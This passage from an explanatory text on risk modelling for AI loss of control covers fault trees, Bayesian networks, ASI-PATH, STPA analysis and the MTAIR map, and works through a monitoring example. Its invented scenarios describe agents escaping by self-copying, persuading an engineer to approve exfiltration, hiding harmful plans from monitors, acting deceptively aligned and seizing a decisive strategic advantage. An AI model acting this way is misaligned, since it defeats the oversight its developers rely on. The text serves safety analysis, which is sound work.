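Simple calculations on fault trees treat failures as independent, but the same quality in an agent can defeat several safeguards. Suppose two safeguards each fail 90% of the time against highly skilled agents and 10% of the time against the rest, and the two sorts of agent are equally common. Each safeguard fails half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that both fail. If the safeguards fail independently among agents of the same skill level, the correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% and 1%.

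A Bayesian network can represent this. The builder draws an arrow to each node from the nodes that directly affect it, its *parents*, and gives each node a *conditional probability table*, which lists its probability for every combination of its parents' values. For the invented developer, the builder might add a node for the agents' hacking skill, K, with arrows to all three events in the chain. The calculation becomes:

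P(C by this route) = Σ P(k) × P(H | k) × P(U | H, k) × P(C | H, U, k)

The sum runs over the possible levels of skill, so we calculate the chain once for each level and weight each result by that level's probability.

This form is best for updating beliefs on new evidence, because we can also calculate against the arrows, from effects back to causes. If an alarm sounds, we can raise the probability that an agent is pursuing a harmful plan. If a new benchmark shows that the agents are better at hacking than expected, the estimates for all three later events change. Jackson and colleagues add that results from red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can update a network in the same way.

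Filling in the probability tables takes the most work, and it usually relies on expert judgement. A node with two parents, each with two values, needs four rows, and one with ten such parents needs 1,024. The arrows are a further assumption, which Touzet and colleagues warn can be difficult to validate fully. Leaving out an arrow implies that one node has no direct effect on another, and it is easy to do this by accident.

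### Safety measures as decisions

If companies install the most monitoring where their agents are most dangerous, monitored agents might cause more serious incidents across the industry than unmonitored ones. Someone who knew only that a company had extensive monitoring could then correctly infer that its agents were probably dangerous, but this correlation would not be evidence that removing the monitors would make the company safer.

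The problem comes from treating the monitor as something merely observed, when somebody chose to install it. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed mathematics for predicting the effects of interventions. Influence diagrams also address this problem. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) describes an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with added decision nodes, whose values people can choose. The invented developer would calculate the probability of catastrophe with the decision node set to "install the monitor", then again with it set to "don't install". The difference between the two probabilities is the effect of the measure, provided that the rest of the diagram is right. A full influence diagram also has a node for how good or bad each result would be, including the cost of the measure.

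A decision node also helps in practice because the builder has to name the options and the person who chooses between them. For example, "better monitoring" isn't an option until somebody specifies which monitor to use, on which agents, and what it would replace.

### ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH, the model that Barrett and Baum drew up in 2016, combines a fault tree with decision nodes. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers one kind of scenario. Humans build a "seed AI" that improves itself again and again (a "takeoff") until it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough of a lead to take over the world. Six conditions must all hold:

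- a takeoff to superintelligence is possible;
- somebody creates a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

The first three conditions give the AI its advantage, and the other three determine whether it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe. Both groups are necessary because Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of our destiny isn't in itself a catastrophe. If the top event were irreversible loss of control, as in the invented example, the other three conditions would mostly be unnecessary, and work on safe goals would give little protection after the AI had taken control.

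Barrett and Baum divide some of these conditions further. A seed AI might be a new design or an emulation of a whole human brain. Containment can fail because limits on the takeoff fail, because the developers never tried to contain the superintelligence, or because it escapes. Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how these failures combine. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails, but then that it fails if a seed AI takes off *and* the resulting superintelligence is uncontained. The second version fits their definition of containment better, since either barrier, if it held, would keep the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, whereas the "or" version would make containment look much weaker.

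Their safety measures, some of them institutional, enter as decision nodes with arrows to particular failures:

| Safety measure | Failures it acts on |
|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | The creation of each kind of seed AI; building a superintelligence without containment |
| Enhancement of human abilities | Failure to limit a slow takeoff |
| Confinement built into the AI system | Escape from containment |
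| Enforcement by other AIs | Escape from containment |
| Encouragement of safety research | Each way in which attempts to make the AI's goals safe can fail |

Barrett and Baum draw arrows to the failures at the bottom of the tree rather than to the general condition above them, because a measure may work better against some failures than others. A review board might easily notice a large project to imitate parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerges from existing networks. Safety research has 30 arrows, one for each combination of three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each approach can fail, and two periods in which the failure can happen, before or during the takeoff.

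The diagram has no arrows for some other effects. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence, but the diagram shows only the helpful effect of enhancement. They also cite suggestions that an earlier seed AI would take off more slowly and be easier to contain, though people would have had less time to make it safe. A review board that delays the seed AI could therefore make containment harder. Anyone who put numbers on the diagram as it stands would probably overrate both measures, though the gaps aren't errors, since Barrett and Baum present their arrows as illustrative.

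The model has no probabilities, only events that are true or false, and the arrows from the safety measures don't show how large their effects are. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI before the takeoff, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI changes. They don't know whether one of these would be enough or all four are necessary, so they use a gate marked "AND/OR?". If each kind had a 50% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, the chance of overall failure would be about 6% if one success is enough and 94% if all four must succeed. Barrett and Baum propose giving each version of the logic its own probability. That is sensible, but precise estimates for the four measures would still be of little use until somebody works out whether one is enough.

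### Ways around a blocked step

ASI-PATH joins its six conditions with AND, so blocking any one of them would prevent every catastrophe in the tree. The tree leaves out AI catastrophes that don't involve a self-improving seed AI, and blocking a condition wouldn't prevent those.

The researcher Michael Aird drew a set of diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, in which such routes are explicit. The main path starts with people developing hazardous information, such as how to engineer a dangerous pathogen. The information spreads, somebody uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers. Aird then adds three bypass paths:

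- Those who develop the information use it themselves, as when military scientists release a pathogen they made. Controls on publication would not have prevented this.
- An accident during the research causes the harm, so nobody has to spread the information or use it on purpose.
- The harmful event leads directly to existential catastrophe, with no separate period of collapse. Seed banks, which could help survivors restart agriculture, would then have no one to help.

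Aird warns that ignoring these routes could leave both risk estimates and prevention efforts "fatally misguided". Even a measure that completely blocks a step achieves little if most of the risk comes through paths that bypass that step.

In a fault tree, a bypass path is a minimal cut set that doesn't contain the failure being studied. The builder can search for bypass paths mechanically, but only among events already in the tree. The way a failure is defined can create others. In the invented example, a seriously harmful plan counts only if the agent acts without any person's approval. An agent could tell an engineer that it needs to copy a model to an outside server for a backup, and the engineer could approve. The model would then have left the company, even though no seriously harmful plan had begun under the definition.

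A safety measure can also make a bypass path more likely. An agent that meets a blocked network connection may try persuading an employee instead, while a mechanical system such as a pump doesn't adapt to repairs this way. A model builder who keeps the bypass path's probability fixed will therefore overestimate the measure's benefit.

Aird draws the more hopeful lesson from the same diagrams that some steps lie on many routes, so a measure that acts there can reduce several risks together. At the level of harm, Aird gives the example of refuges, which might help people survive an asteroid as well as an engineered pandemic. In the invented example, a cloud company that can find and switch off rogue copies protects against agents that escape by any route, as long as they need rented computers.

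### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers object to the way analysts usually build these diagrams. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, who may be people or machines, try to keep a process within safe limits, and accidents happen when the process goes outside them. This can occur even when every component works as designed.

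Suppose the invented developer's monitor reviews each agent's work half an hour after the agent has finished, exactly as specified. Staff answer every alarm within their target time, and the shutdown command works. An agent copies itself out of the company in ten minutes. An engineer who tested each part against its specification would find no failures, even though the company had lost the agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of agents as taking place after a session ends, so the case isn't far-fetched. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties look for failures of individual parts and so miss dangerous interactions between them. Event trees and bow-ties also need an event that starts the accident, and a gradual loss of control may not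 have one.

The alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages. First, analysts identify the losses they want to avoid and the hazards (dangerous states of the whole system) that could lead to them. Second, they map who controls what, and with what feedback. Third, they work out how each control action could become unsafe. Fourth, they look for the reasons why it might.

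A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to shutting down an agent, the company might not order a shutdown when it should, or might order one when shutting down is itself dangerous. It might also give the order too late, or let the agent start again too soon. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, expect the problems of timing and duration to be especially hard with AI, because AI systems can act so much faster than the people overseeing them. (The lead author is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH.)

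Their study goes through a simple control loop in which humans oversee a system containing an AI, and collects reasons why control might fail in each part of it:

- The controllers' rules for acting may be inadequate. People may see that they should switch a system off and be unwilling to, because their business depends on it. Or they may relax a precaution after a quiet period that was only luck.
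- The controllers may misunderstand the AI. They may underestimate its abilities, or trust tests on which it behaved well because it recognised them as tests.
- The AI may not carry out instructions. One reason is that it has other goals. Another is that it understands the purpose of the system better than the controllers do and judges that obeying would be dangerous.
- The channels between them may fail. Feedback may arrive late or be false, and an AI might reject a genuine command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor.

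Barrett and colleagues also describe how controls weaken over time. Staff become complacent, or their picture of the system falls out of date, and the weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them at once. Following Leveson, they think it is a mistake for investigators to address only the event that set off the accident. Regular audits could find the weaknesses earlier.

The study covers only one basic arrangement, and only during operation. It leaves out interactions among several AI agents, as well as systems that change their own training, and both matter to the invented developer. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete or that STPA is better than other methods.

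The usual objection to such analysis is that it supplies nodes but no probabilities. A company that can afford either faster monitoring or better training for its reviewers learns from STPA that both address real weaknesses, but not which weakness is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Carlucci and colleagues accept this. They do not rank the hazards they found, but offer them as candidates for a developer to prioritise using its own records of incidents and reviews. They also say that different analysts would probably produce different lists. But they doubt that anyone can currently produce sound probabilities for loss of control, because there have been no catastrophic cases and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are immature. If they are right, a fault tree with probabilities may be no better grounded than a list of hazards without them.

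Much of the objection is to what people put in the diagrams, and a builder can address that part by choosing different nodes. The node "no one orders a shutdown before the agent has copied itself out" would cover the agent that escapes in ten minutes, which "the monitor fails" would not. It describes an event, so it could go straight into the fault tree or the event tree. A Bayesian network can also have a node for a condition, such as "the monitor is slower than the agents". It therefore makes sense to use STPA to find nodes before drawing the links. The objection still applies to gradual change, particularly when the consequences of a failure feed back into its causes.

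### Feedback

Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop of this kind at a company that uses AI coding agents. An agent writes code, reviewers accept it, and the agent then reads the company's code as background for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgement, so any bias the agents share gets into the checks that should catch it.

The natural drawing has an arrow from weak checks (W) to biased code being accepted (Q), and another from Q back to W. A Bayesian network can't contain this cycle. It calculates the probability of each case by multiplying the probabilities of the nodes given their parents, which only works if the nodes can be ordered so that parents come before their children. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the checks are weak exactly when biased code is accepted. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities, W given Q and Q given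 W, gives 1 for the case where both are true, and the same calculation gives 1 for the case where neither is. These add up to 2, but the probabilities of all possible cases must add up to 1.

The repair is to give each node a date. Weak checks in January make it likelier that reviewers accept biased code in January, which makes weak checks likelier in February, and so on. Every arrow within a month runs from W to Q, and every arrow between months runs forwards, so no circle remains. For each month *t*, the builder needs two tables:

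P(Qₜ | Wₜ) and P(Wₜ₊₁ | Wₜ, Qₜ)

This is a dynamic Bayesian network, which takes a lot of work to build because ten nodes over twelve months become 120. Builders usually save work by using the same probability tables every month, but those tables may stop being accurate if the developer replaces its AI model partway through the year. Carlucci and colleagues point out that such a replacement can change the agents' behaviour overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. The tables also require evidence about how fast the checks weaken, which only the developers are likely to have. Small errors in a monthly rate also compound. Something that grows by 5% a month is 1.8 times as large after a year, and at 10% a month it is 3.1 times as large.

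Feedback can also lower the risk. Aird, whose diagrams omit feedback, mentions that a less severe catastrophe could make people more cautious about later research. In the invented example, a serious incident in March would probably lead the company to tighten its controls for the rest of the year. A network without dates would not show this effect.

For loops as slow as these, the builder of a one-year model can often leave out the dates by fixing the strength of the checks at its current level and repeating the estimate every few months. This doesn't work for a loop that finishes in an afternoon, such as when an agent tries to get past a control, learns from the refusal and tries again. The builder then needs either time steps of minutes or a single node for whether the agent eventually gets past the control.

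## A large worked map, from research agendas to catastrophe

ASI-PATH and the invented developer's diagrams begin with safety measures that somebody could put in place. Much safety work happens earlier, in research that may produce a usable measure years from now. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) tried to map the whole path from research agendas to states in which catastrophe is very likely.

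### From a diagram of disagreements to a risk model

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Cottier and Shah (2019) posted online. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* mapped disputed hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI would pursue goals at all, so that researchers could find out where they disagreed. It left out some important premises, such as that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, because hardly anyone in the field contested them. That is sensible in a guide to a debate, but a risk model also needs the uncontested premises because the catastrophe depends on them just as much.

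Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team that expanded the diagram, and Cottier joined them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year of work. The team published its map in a series of posts starting in July 2021, and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). It drew the map in Analytica, a program for building decision models, so that users could later enter probabilities and calculate with them.

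An arrow on this map means that information about the first node changes our estimate of the second, which is a weaker link than in the invented example, where arrows are causal. For instance, the map has a module of analogies with human evolution, which may be evidence about how fast AI will improve, but evolution doesn't cause AI progress. Anyone who uses the map to judge a safety measure has to check that each arrow along the route is also causal.

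Most of the map concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the team defined as machines that can, individually or collectively, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or quickly learn to. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" because many people think that term carries assumptions about what advanced AI will be like. Under the team's definition, a large set of specialised programs could collectively count as HLMI even if none was generally intelligent.

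### What one agenda needs in order to succeed

The team worked out one agenda, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in more detail than the others. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed IDA as a way to make AI more capable without making it less safe. Developers start with something they trust, such as a person. They *amplify* it, for example by letting many copies work on a problem together. They then *distil* the result by training a single new system that is more capable than the original, though less capable than the amplified group, and repeat both steps with the new system. Every step has to preserve alignment, or errors will carry over into all later systems. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes the goal as a competitive AI that never intentionally pursues something harmful to us and that people can still correct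 once it is running.

On MTAIR's map, IDA succeeds only if all of the following hold:

- **The research finishes in time.** The map compares the year in which the research is good enough with the year in which HLMI arrives. The first date depends on investment and on chance. It may come sooner if people recognise some event as a "fire alarm" for HLMI and speed up safety research.
- **The method is competitive.** Training must not cost too much, the finished system must perform well enough in use, and teams of aligned agents must be able to reach any level of capability. If any of these fails, developers have a reason to build something else.
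- **The training objective is correct.** Every system that scores as well as possible on the objective must at least be trying to do what its overseers want.

Competitiveness has three parts, so there are five conditions in total. If each had an 80% chance of holding (an invented figure) and they were independent, IDA would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

Even then, a correct objective would settle only what training rewards, which researchers call *outer alignment*. The trained system could still acquire some other goal that happens to earn the same reward, a failure of *inner alignment*. The team defined success for IDA as a clear, tested procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual HLMI, but its conditions for success establish only outer alignment. The team said it was unsure which parts of the problem IDA was supposed to solve, and it dealt with inner alignment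 in a separate module on whether training would produce systems with goals of their own.

### From a successful agenda to misaligned AI

If IDA succeeds and the resulting HLMI has the intended aims, the team treats that HLMI as *corrigible*, meaning people can correct it when it misbehaves. Corrigibility makes it more likely that humanity can "correct course as we go" by fixing dangerous behaviour as it appears.

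Other paths besides IDA also lead to that node. HLMI might turn out to be corrigible by default, or another agenda might make it so. People might also correct an incorrigible HLMI, but they would need to notice the problem and have time to fix it. Noticing is harder if the system is deceptively aligned, and there is less time if AI is improving fast. Alternatively, AI systems close to HLMI might advance safety research more than capabilities.

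The map also has a route that doesn't rely on correcting mistakes, which is to align HLMI before it arrives. Some agendas aim at this directly, for example by trying to give a system the right values on the first attempt. The team then defines misaligned HLMI by a conjunction:

Misaligned HLMI = HLMI arises AND people cannot correct course AND nobody aligned HLMI ahead of time

IDA acts on the second condition. If somebody aligns HLMI ahead of time by another method, IDA's success makes no difference here, because the conjunction is already false. IDA also aims to have a method ready before HLMI arrives, but the map links it only to course correction. The team says most people in the AI safety community think HLMI must be aligned ahead of time. Someone who is sure of this and reads the map literally would wrongly conclude that IDA is nearly useless. The team said that other agendas should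 fit into the ahead-of-time module too, so the link is probably missing because the map is unfinished.

The conjunction doesn't specify how badly misaligned an HLMI has to be, so the team needed another node to identify the cases that end in catastrophe.

### From misaligned AI to catastrophe

That node is a decisive strategic advantage, which MTAIR assigns to a "project". A project might be a team in a technology company, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue group, together with its AI. It can gain the advantage only if governments, laws and other AI systems fail to stop it. It might do so before any competitors arrive, by overtaking existing ones, or as part of a coalition of projects.

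Nobody knows how large a lead this takes, so the team calculated one case that would almost certainly be enough, in which the project outgrows the rest of the world economy. Suppose the project starts with a share *s* of world output and multiplies its output by *k* each year, while everyone else's stays the same. It reaches half of world output after *T* years, where:

s × kᵀ = 1 − s

With invented figures of 0.1% for *s* and 10 for *k*, *T* is about three years. If the project's lead over its rivals lasts longer than that, the project takes over without force or manipulation. The team treats the chance of this as a lower bound on the chance of a decisive advantage, because a takeover may need far fewer resources. Napoleon, for example, built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not before it.

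A project that could take over might not try. The team therefore defines "catastrophically misaligned HLMI" by another conjunction:

Catastrophically misaligned HLMI = the lead project achieves a decisive strategic advantage AND the lead project is misaligned

Each half can be true in two ways. The project will pursue the advantage if its AI seeks influence for its own purposes, or if the AI is aligned with the project's members and they tell it to. The project counts as misaligned if its AI is misaligned, or if the AI is technically sound but the people directing it have aims bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

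The second version of each half is a path that bypasses all technical alignment work. If IDA succeeds, a group that wants to seize the world can still do so, and it now has an AI that reliably carries out its wishes. Success could make this path more likely, since would-be tyrants have little use for an AI they can't direct. The team included the path but didn't estimate its share of the total risk, so we can't tell how much IDA would reduce that total.

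Misalignment and a decisive advantage also share causes. Rapid progress leaves less time to correct a misaligned AI, and it widens the lead of whichever project is ahead. Deceptive alignment makes misbehaviour harder to notice, and a deceptive AI already seeks some influence, because it behaves well in order to be deployed. Misalignment and a decisive advantage therefore probably tend to occur together, so multiplying their average probabilities would understate the risk of both occurring.

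### Catastrophe without a single winner

The map has a second group of outcomes in which no project gains a decisive advantage. The team calls these "loss of control", a narrower use of the phrase than in the invented example, where it covers any irreversible loss of human control. There are three:

- In a *slow-rolling catastrophe*, many AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
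- In a *correlated automation failure*, many AI systems that seek influence collectively take power from humans.
- In *extreme Moloch*, AI helps people and groups get what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value. The name comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

| Condition | Slow-rolling catastrophe | Correlated automation failure | Extreme Moloch |
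|---|---|---|---|
| No project or coalition gains a decisive advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI is misaligned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Society depends on AI | Probably | Probably | No |
| Further condition | The stand-ins diverge far enough from what people want | The AI systems seek influence | Competition is extreme enough to destroy most of what people value |

Dependence on AI matters for the first two because a society that could manage without AI could switch the systems off or recover after a collapse. In extreme Moloch, people might keep using AI to compete even if they could give it up.

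IDA could help prevent the first two outcomes but not the third. The first row of the table also affects how we should judge measures against a takeover. Suppose an international agreement stops any project from gaining a decisive advantage. This prevents catastrophically misaligned HLMI, but it also meets the one condition that all three loss-of-control outcomes share. If HLMI is still misaligned and society still depends on it, the agreement has moved some of the risk to other parts of the map. A modeler who looked only at the takeover node would overstate how much the agreement reduces overall risk.

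### Why the map stops before the catastrophe

All of these outcomes are points of no return. The team didn't model the catastrophe itself in detail because it could unfold in so many ways. This omission matters little for comparing research agendas, since the agendas on the map affect much earlier steps. An analyst comparing bunkers with food stockpiles would need a model of the later steps.

The team also assumes that a misaligned project with a decisive advantage will cause an existential catastrophe. This is nearly true by definition, because the team counts a project's interests as misaligned only if the project would cause such a catastrophe after neutralising its opponents. Whether a given project meets that definition is an open question, because an AI could have badly wrong aims and still leave humanity a tolerable future.

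### What the team could not model

The team acknowledged that the safety research part of the map was the least finished. In the map, each agenda either succeeds or fails, though research that misses its main goal may still produce useful ideas. It would be easy to give the node a third value for partial success, but somebody would then have to estimate how a partly successful IDA changes the chance that HLMI is corrigible. The team didn't know how researchers thought about this.

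The same problem arose with agendas that complement one another. IDA might supply a correct training objective, while work on another agenda might produce ways to check that a system has adopted it. Neither would be enough alone. If the map has a separate path for each agenda, with no node where they combine, it understates the contribution of both.

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, fits such a map especially badly. Researchers may use it to inspect a finished model, guide training, or design models that are easier to understand from the start. These uses interact, because an overseer who can inspect a model can also give it better feedback in training. Several other AI safety proposals depend on interpretability. The team put a few interpretability nodes in the module on inner alignment, where the research might help people detect deception or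 train systems to avoid it. They concluded that the map's largely separate paths suited this research poorly.

The team couldn't establish the core disagreement about MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent designs", a more theoretical agenda. It described three possibilities and asked for comments, but no consensus emerged. It eventually drew a simpler version that covers whether such designs are possible, how difficult they are, and whether the research would finish in time.

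The map also has gaps at its other end, where the team left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. The team also thought the map's logic was too binary, since real outcomes would differ by degree. If an agent escapes from the invented developer and cloud companies shut down every copy within a week, MTAIR's map has no path for that recovery. Anyone using the map to choose between safety measures would therefore miss that a plan for finding and stopping escaped agents makes such a recovery possible.

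### Agendas without a clear account of their effects

The team blamed some of these gaps on its own unfinished work, but it also found that many agendas had no clear account of how they would reduce the risk. The team formed this judgment while trying to draw the arrows and did not survey the field systematically. The judgment is still informative, because the team had read widely, consulted researchers and wanted to include the agendas. If the team couldn't tell which failure an agenda was meant to prevent, a funder reading a summary probably can't either.

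The team asked researchers to fill the gap and wrote a condensed description of an imaginary agenda to show what would help. One researcher, who was preparing for AI that works like the human brain, replied that this work was useful mainly if human intelligence runs on learning algorithms that people can understand, and if people work those algorithms out before anyone builds HLMI another way. The work aimed to find a reliable way to set such a system's motives, or to show that none exists. The researcher saw many possible paths to catastrophe if nobody can control those motives, and felt no need to say which were more likely.

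That account covers the first half of the chain well, which may be all a researcher needs to decide what to work on. A model that compares agendas must also include the second half, from failure to catastrophe. Two agendas might be equally likely to prevent their chosen failures, but one could matter ten times as much because the failure it targets leads to catastrophe ten times as often.

### What became of the expert estimates

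In the longer term, the MTAIR team planned to ask experts for a probability at each node. Analytica would then draw thousands of random cases from those estimates and count how often each catastrophe occurred. The team also intended to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-range forecasts and the chance that the map itself was wrong.

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts for numbers would be premature because they may understand the same terms differently. People can also disagree about things other than probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks published arguments about AI risk into premises and marks where they diverge. One basic disagreement it finds between the investor Marc Andreessen and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is over whether the case for existential risk contains anything testable, which asking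 each of them for the probability of catastrophe wouldn't reveal.

The team therefore began with *pile sorting*, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, arranges them into groups, adds any that are missing, and explains the choices to an interviewer. By comparing the groupings, the team hoped to learn which concepts experts shared before it asked about probabilities.

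When the team described this plan, it had tested pile sorting only on its own members. It had not yet found a good way to summarise the results, and the next steps depended on feedback. The summary of the 2022 report describes software that can take probability estimates, but it mentions no expert estimates. The planned interviews with outside experts do not seem to have led to any published results. MTAIR therefore produced a map of how the parts of the argument might fit together, but no estimate of the risk or of how much any agenda would lower it.

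### Automating the map

Maps like this take a lot of work to build. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a later master's thesis, presents AMTAIR, a program meant to automate this work by using language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The language model first identifies the claims in a text and which of them influence which. The program then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model searches the text for answers, converting words such as "likely" into numbers.

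Most texts don't give all the probabilities. AMTAIR fills in the missing ones with the most evenly spread distribution, which assumes as little as possible. Meyer calls this conservative, but for a yes-or-no event with no other information it means 50%, which would be an alarmingly high probability to assign to human extinction just because an author didn't give one.

Meyer tried the program on Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which already states its probabilities, and on a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. For the second paper, two people also independently extracted a network by hand. Meyer reports in the thesis chapter *AMTAIR* that they agreed almost perfectly on the main causal structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. They differed partly because of wording such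 as the claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", to which Meyer thinks reasonable readers could assign any probability from 40% to 70%.

Each person needed four to six hours, and the program took under two minutes. This is the only comparison with measured times, though the thesis's abstract makes the larger claim that AMTAIR turns weeks of work into minutes. The program's accuracy remains mostly unknown. Meyer leaves comprehensive validation to future work, and the section summarising the validation results largely describes what tests "would likely reveal".

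The agreement between the two readers also concerns only what the paper claims. Two people and a program can all draw the same arrow from a text even if the causal claim it represents is false. The policy analysis that Meyer sketches with Carlsmith's argument likewise depends on inputs that may be false. In it, a rule requiring safety certification cuts the risk from about 5% to about 1.2%, but nearly all of that reduction comes from an assumption, based loosely on regulation in other fields, that certification would be 80% to 90% effective.

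AMTAIR may be more useful for finding faults in arguments. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer observes that when the program fails to determine whether one claim supports another or is merely related to it, the text is often ambiguous on that point. A researcher could run a draft account of a safety agenda through the program to find which links a reader would have to guess. This would have helped MTAIR with agendas whose accounts were vague, though not with those that had no written account.

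## Calculating what a safety measure changes

We can use a diagram and some probabilities to calculate how much a safety measure lowers the risk. The arithmetic is easy, but most mistakes come from assuming that the rest of the model stays the same once the measure is in place.

### Observing and intervening

Some invented numbers show how misleading the correlation between monitoring and incidents can be. Half the companies in an industry run highly capable agents and half run less capable ones. A monitor halves the yearly chance of a serious incident for both groups:

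| | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable agents | 40% | 20% |
| Less capable agents | 10% | 5% |

Companies with highly capable agents are more worried, so 80% of them install the monitor, compared with 20% of other companies. In a year, 17% of companies with the monitor have an incident, compared with 16% of those without it, so the monitor looks slightly harmful.

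Pearl's *do-operator* is notation that distinguishes intervening from observing. P(C | M) is the probability of catastrophe where we observe measure M. P(C | do(M)) is the probability if somebody puts M in place, whatever the companies would otherwise have chosen. To calculate P(C | do(M)) here, we weight the incident rate in each capability group by that group's share of the whole industry, which is half. Incidents then happen at 12.5% of companies if all of them have the monitor and 25% if none do, so the monitor halves the rate after all. This adjustment works because we assumed that only capability influences both which companies install a monitor and which have incidents.

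For an intermediate node with possible states *f*, the risk under a measure *m* is:

P(C | do(m)) = Σ P(f | do(m)) × P(C | f, do(m))

If the node is a failure that either happens or doesn't, the sum has two terms. The formula always holds, but it requires a new estimate of how dangerous the failure is for every measure. A builder would much rather estimate that danger once. This is legitimate if the measure affects the outcome only through the node, and if the node and the outcome have no common cause. The benefit of the measure is then a product of two differences:

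Reduction in risk = [P(F | do(no m)) − P(F | do(m))] × [P(C | F) − P(C | no F)]

The two differences correspond to the claims that the measure makes the failure less likely and that the failure makes catastrophe more likely. If either difference is zero, the measure does not change the probability of catastrophe through this failure.

The requirement about common causes is easy to overlook. Suppose skilled agents are more likely to attempt a harmful plan and more likely to succeed, and new training works only on less skilled agents. The training affects the outcome only by preventing plans, but the average remaining plan is more likely to succeed because a skilled agent is more likely to be behind it. A node for skill, like the one in the Bayesian network, lets the model account for this change.

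### Fewer failures, but worse ones

In the invented example, let the chance that an agent pursues a seriously harmful plan during the year be 0.10. The company fails to stop such a plan with probability 0.20, and an unstopped plan leads to an irreversible loss of control with probability 0.05. The risk by this route is:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

The developer then introduces training that halves the chance of a harmful plan, to 0.05. If the other two numbers stay the same, the risk also halves, to 0.0005.

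The other two numbers may not stay the same, however. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful plan. In an open plan, the agent makes no effort to hide what it is doing, and the company fails to stop it only 5% of the time. In a concealed plan, the agent does hide it, and the company fails 80% of the time. Open plans have a probability of 0.08 and concealed plans 0.02, which gives the same totals as before. But trainers can correct only what they see, so suppose that the training removes open plans and leaves the concealed ones alone:

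| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open plan | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Concealed plan | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Either kind of plan | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plan not stopped, given that there is one | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe by this route | 0.001 | 0.000875 |

The training has halved the number of failures but reduced the risk by only 12.5%. Although the monitoring works as well as before, the company stops a smaller share of plans because the training has eliminated most of the ones it used to stop easily.

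Replacing the single node with two, one for open plans and one for concealed plans, repairs the model:

P(C | do(m)) = 0.05 × [0.05 × P(open | do(m)) + 0.80 × P(concealed | do(m))]

Now the training acts only through the nodes, and the developer can use the same 0.05 and 0.80 to judge any other training method. The builder could instead keep one node and re-estimate the chance of stopping a plan after each new measure, but this is easy to forget. A node needs splitting when it contains cases with different consequences and a measure can change their proportions. Splitting by the agent's motive, for example, would be pointless if the company were equally likely to stop a plan whatever the motive.

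Training could also turn some open plans into concealed ones. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) worry that representation engineering, a method that changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty, may teach systems to deceive more effectively instead of making them honest. In the invented example, a concealed plan is 16 times as likely as an open one to go unstopped. If training cuts open plans by 0.05 but a tenth of that amount returns as concealed plans, the total for both kinds falls by 45%, from 0.10 to 0.055, yet the risk rises by 7.5%.

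### Adding the rest of the risk

Catastrophe could also happen through a bypass path, such as the agent persuading an engineer to approve copying a model to an outside server. We'll give all such paths a combined, invented probability of 0.0005 and assume the training doesn't affect them. For probabilities this small, we can add the routes' probabilities, so the training that halved the failures cuts the total risk from 0.0015 to 0.001375, or by about 8%.

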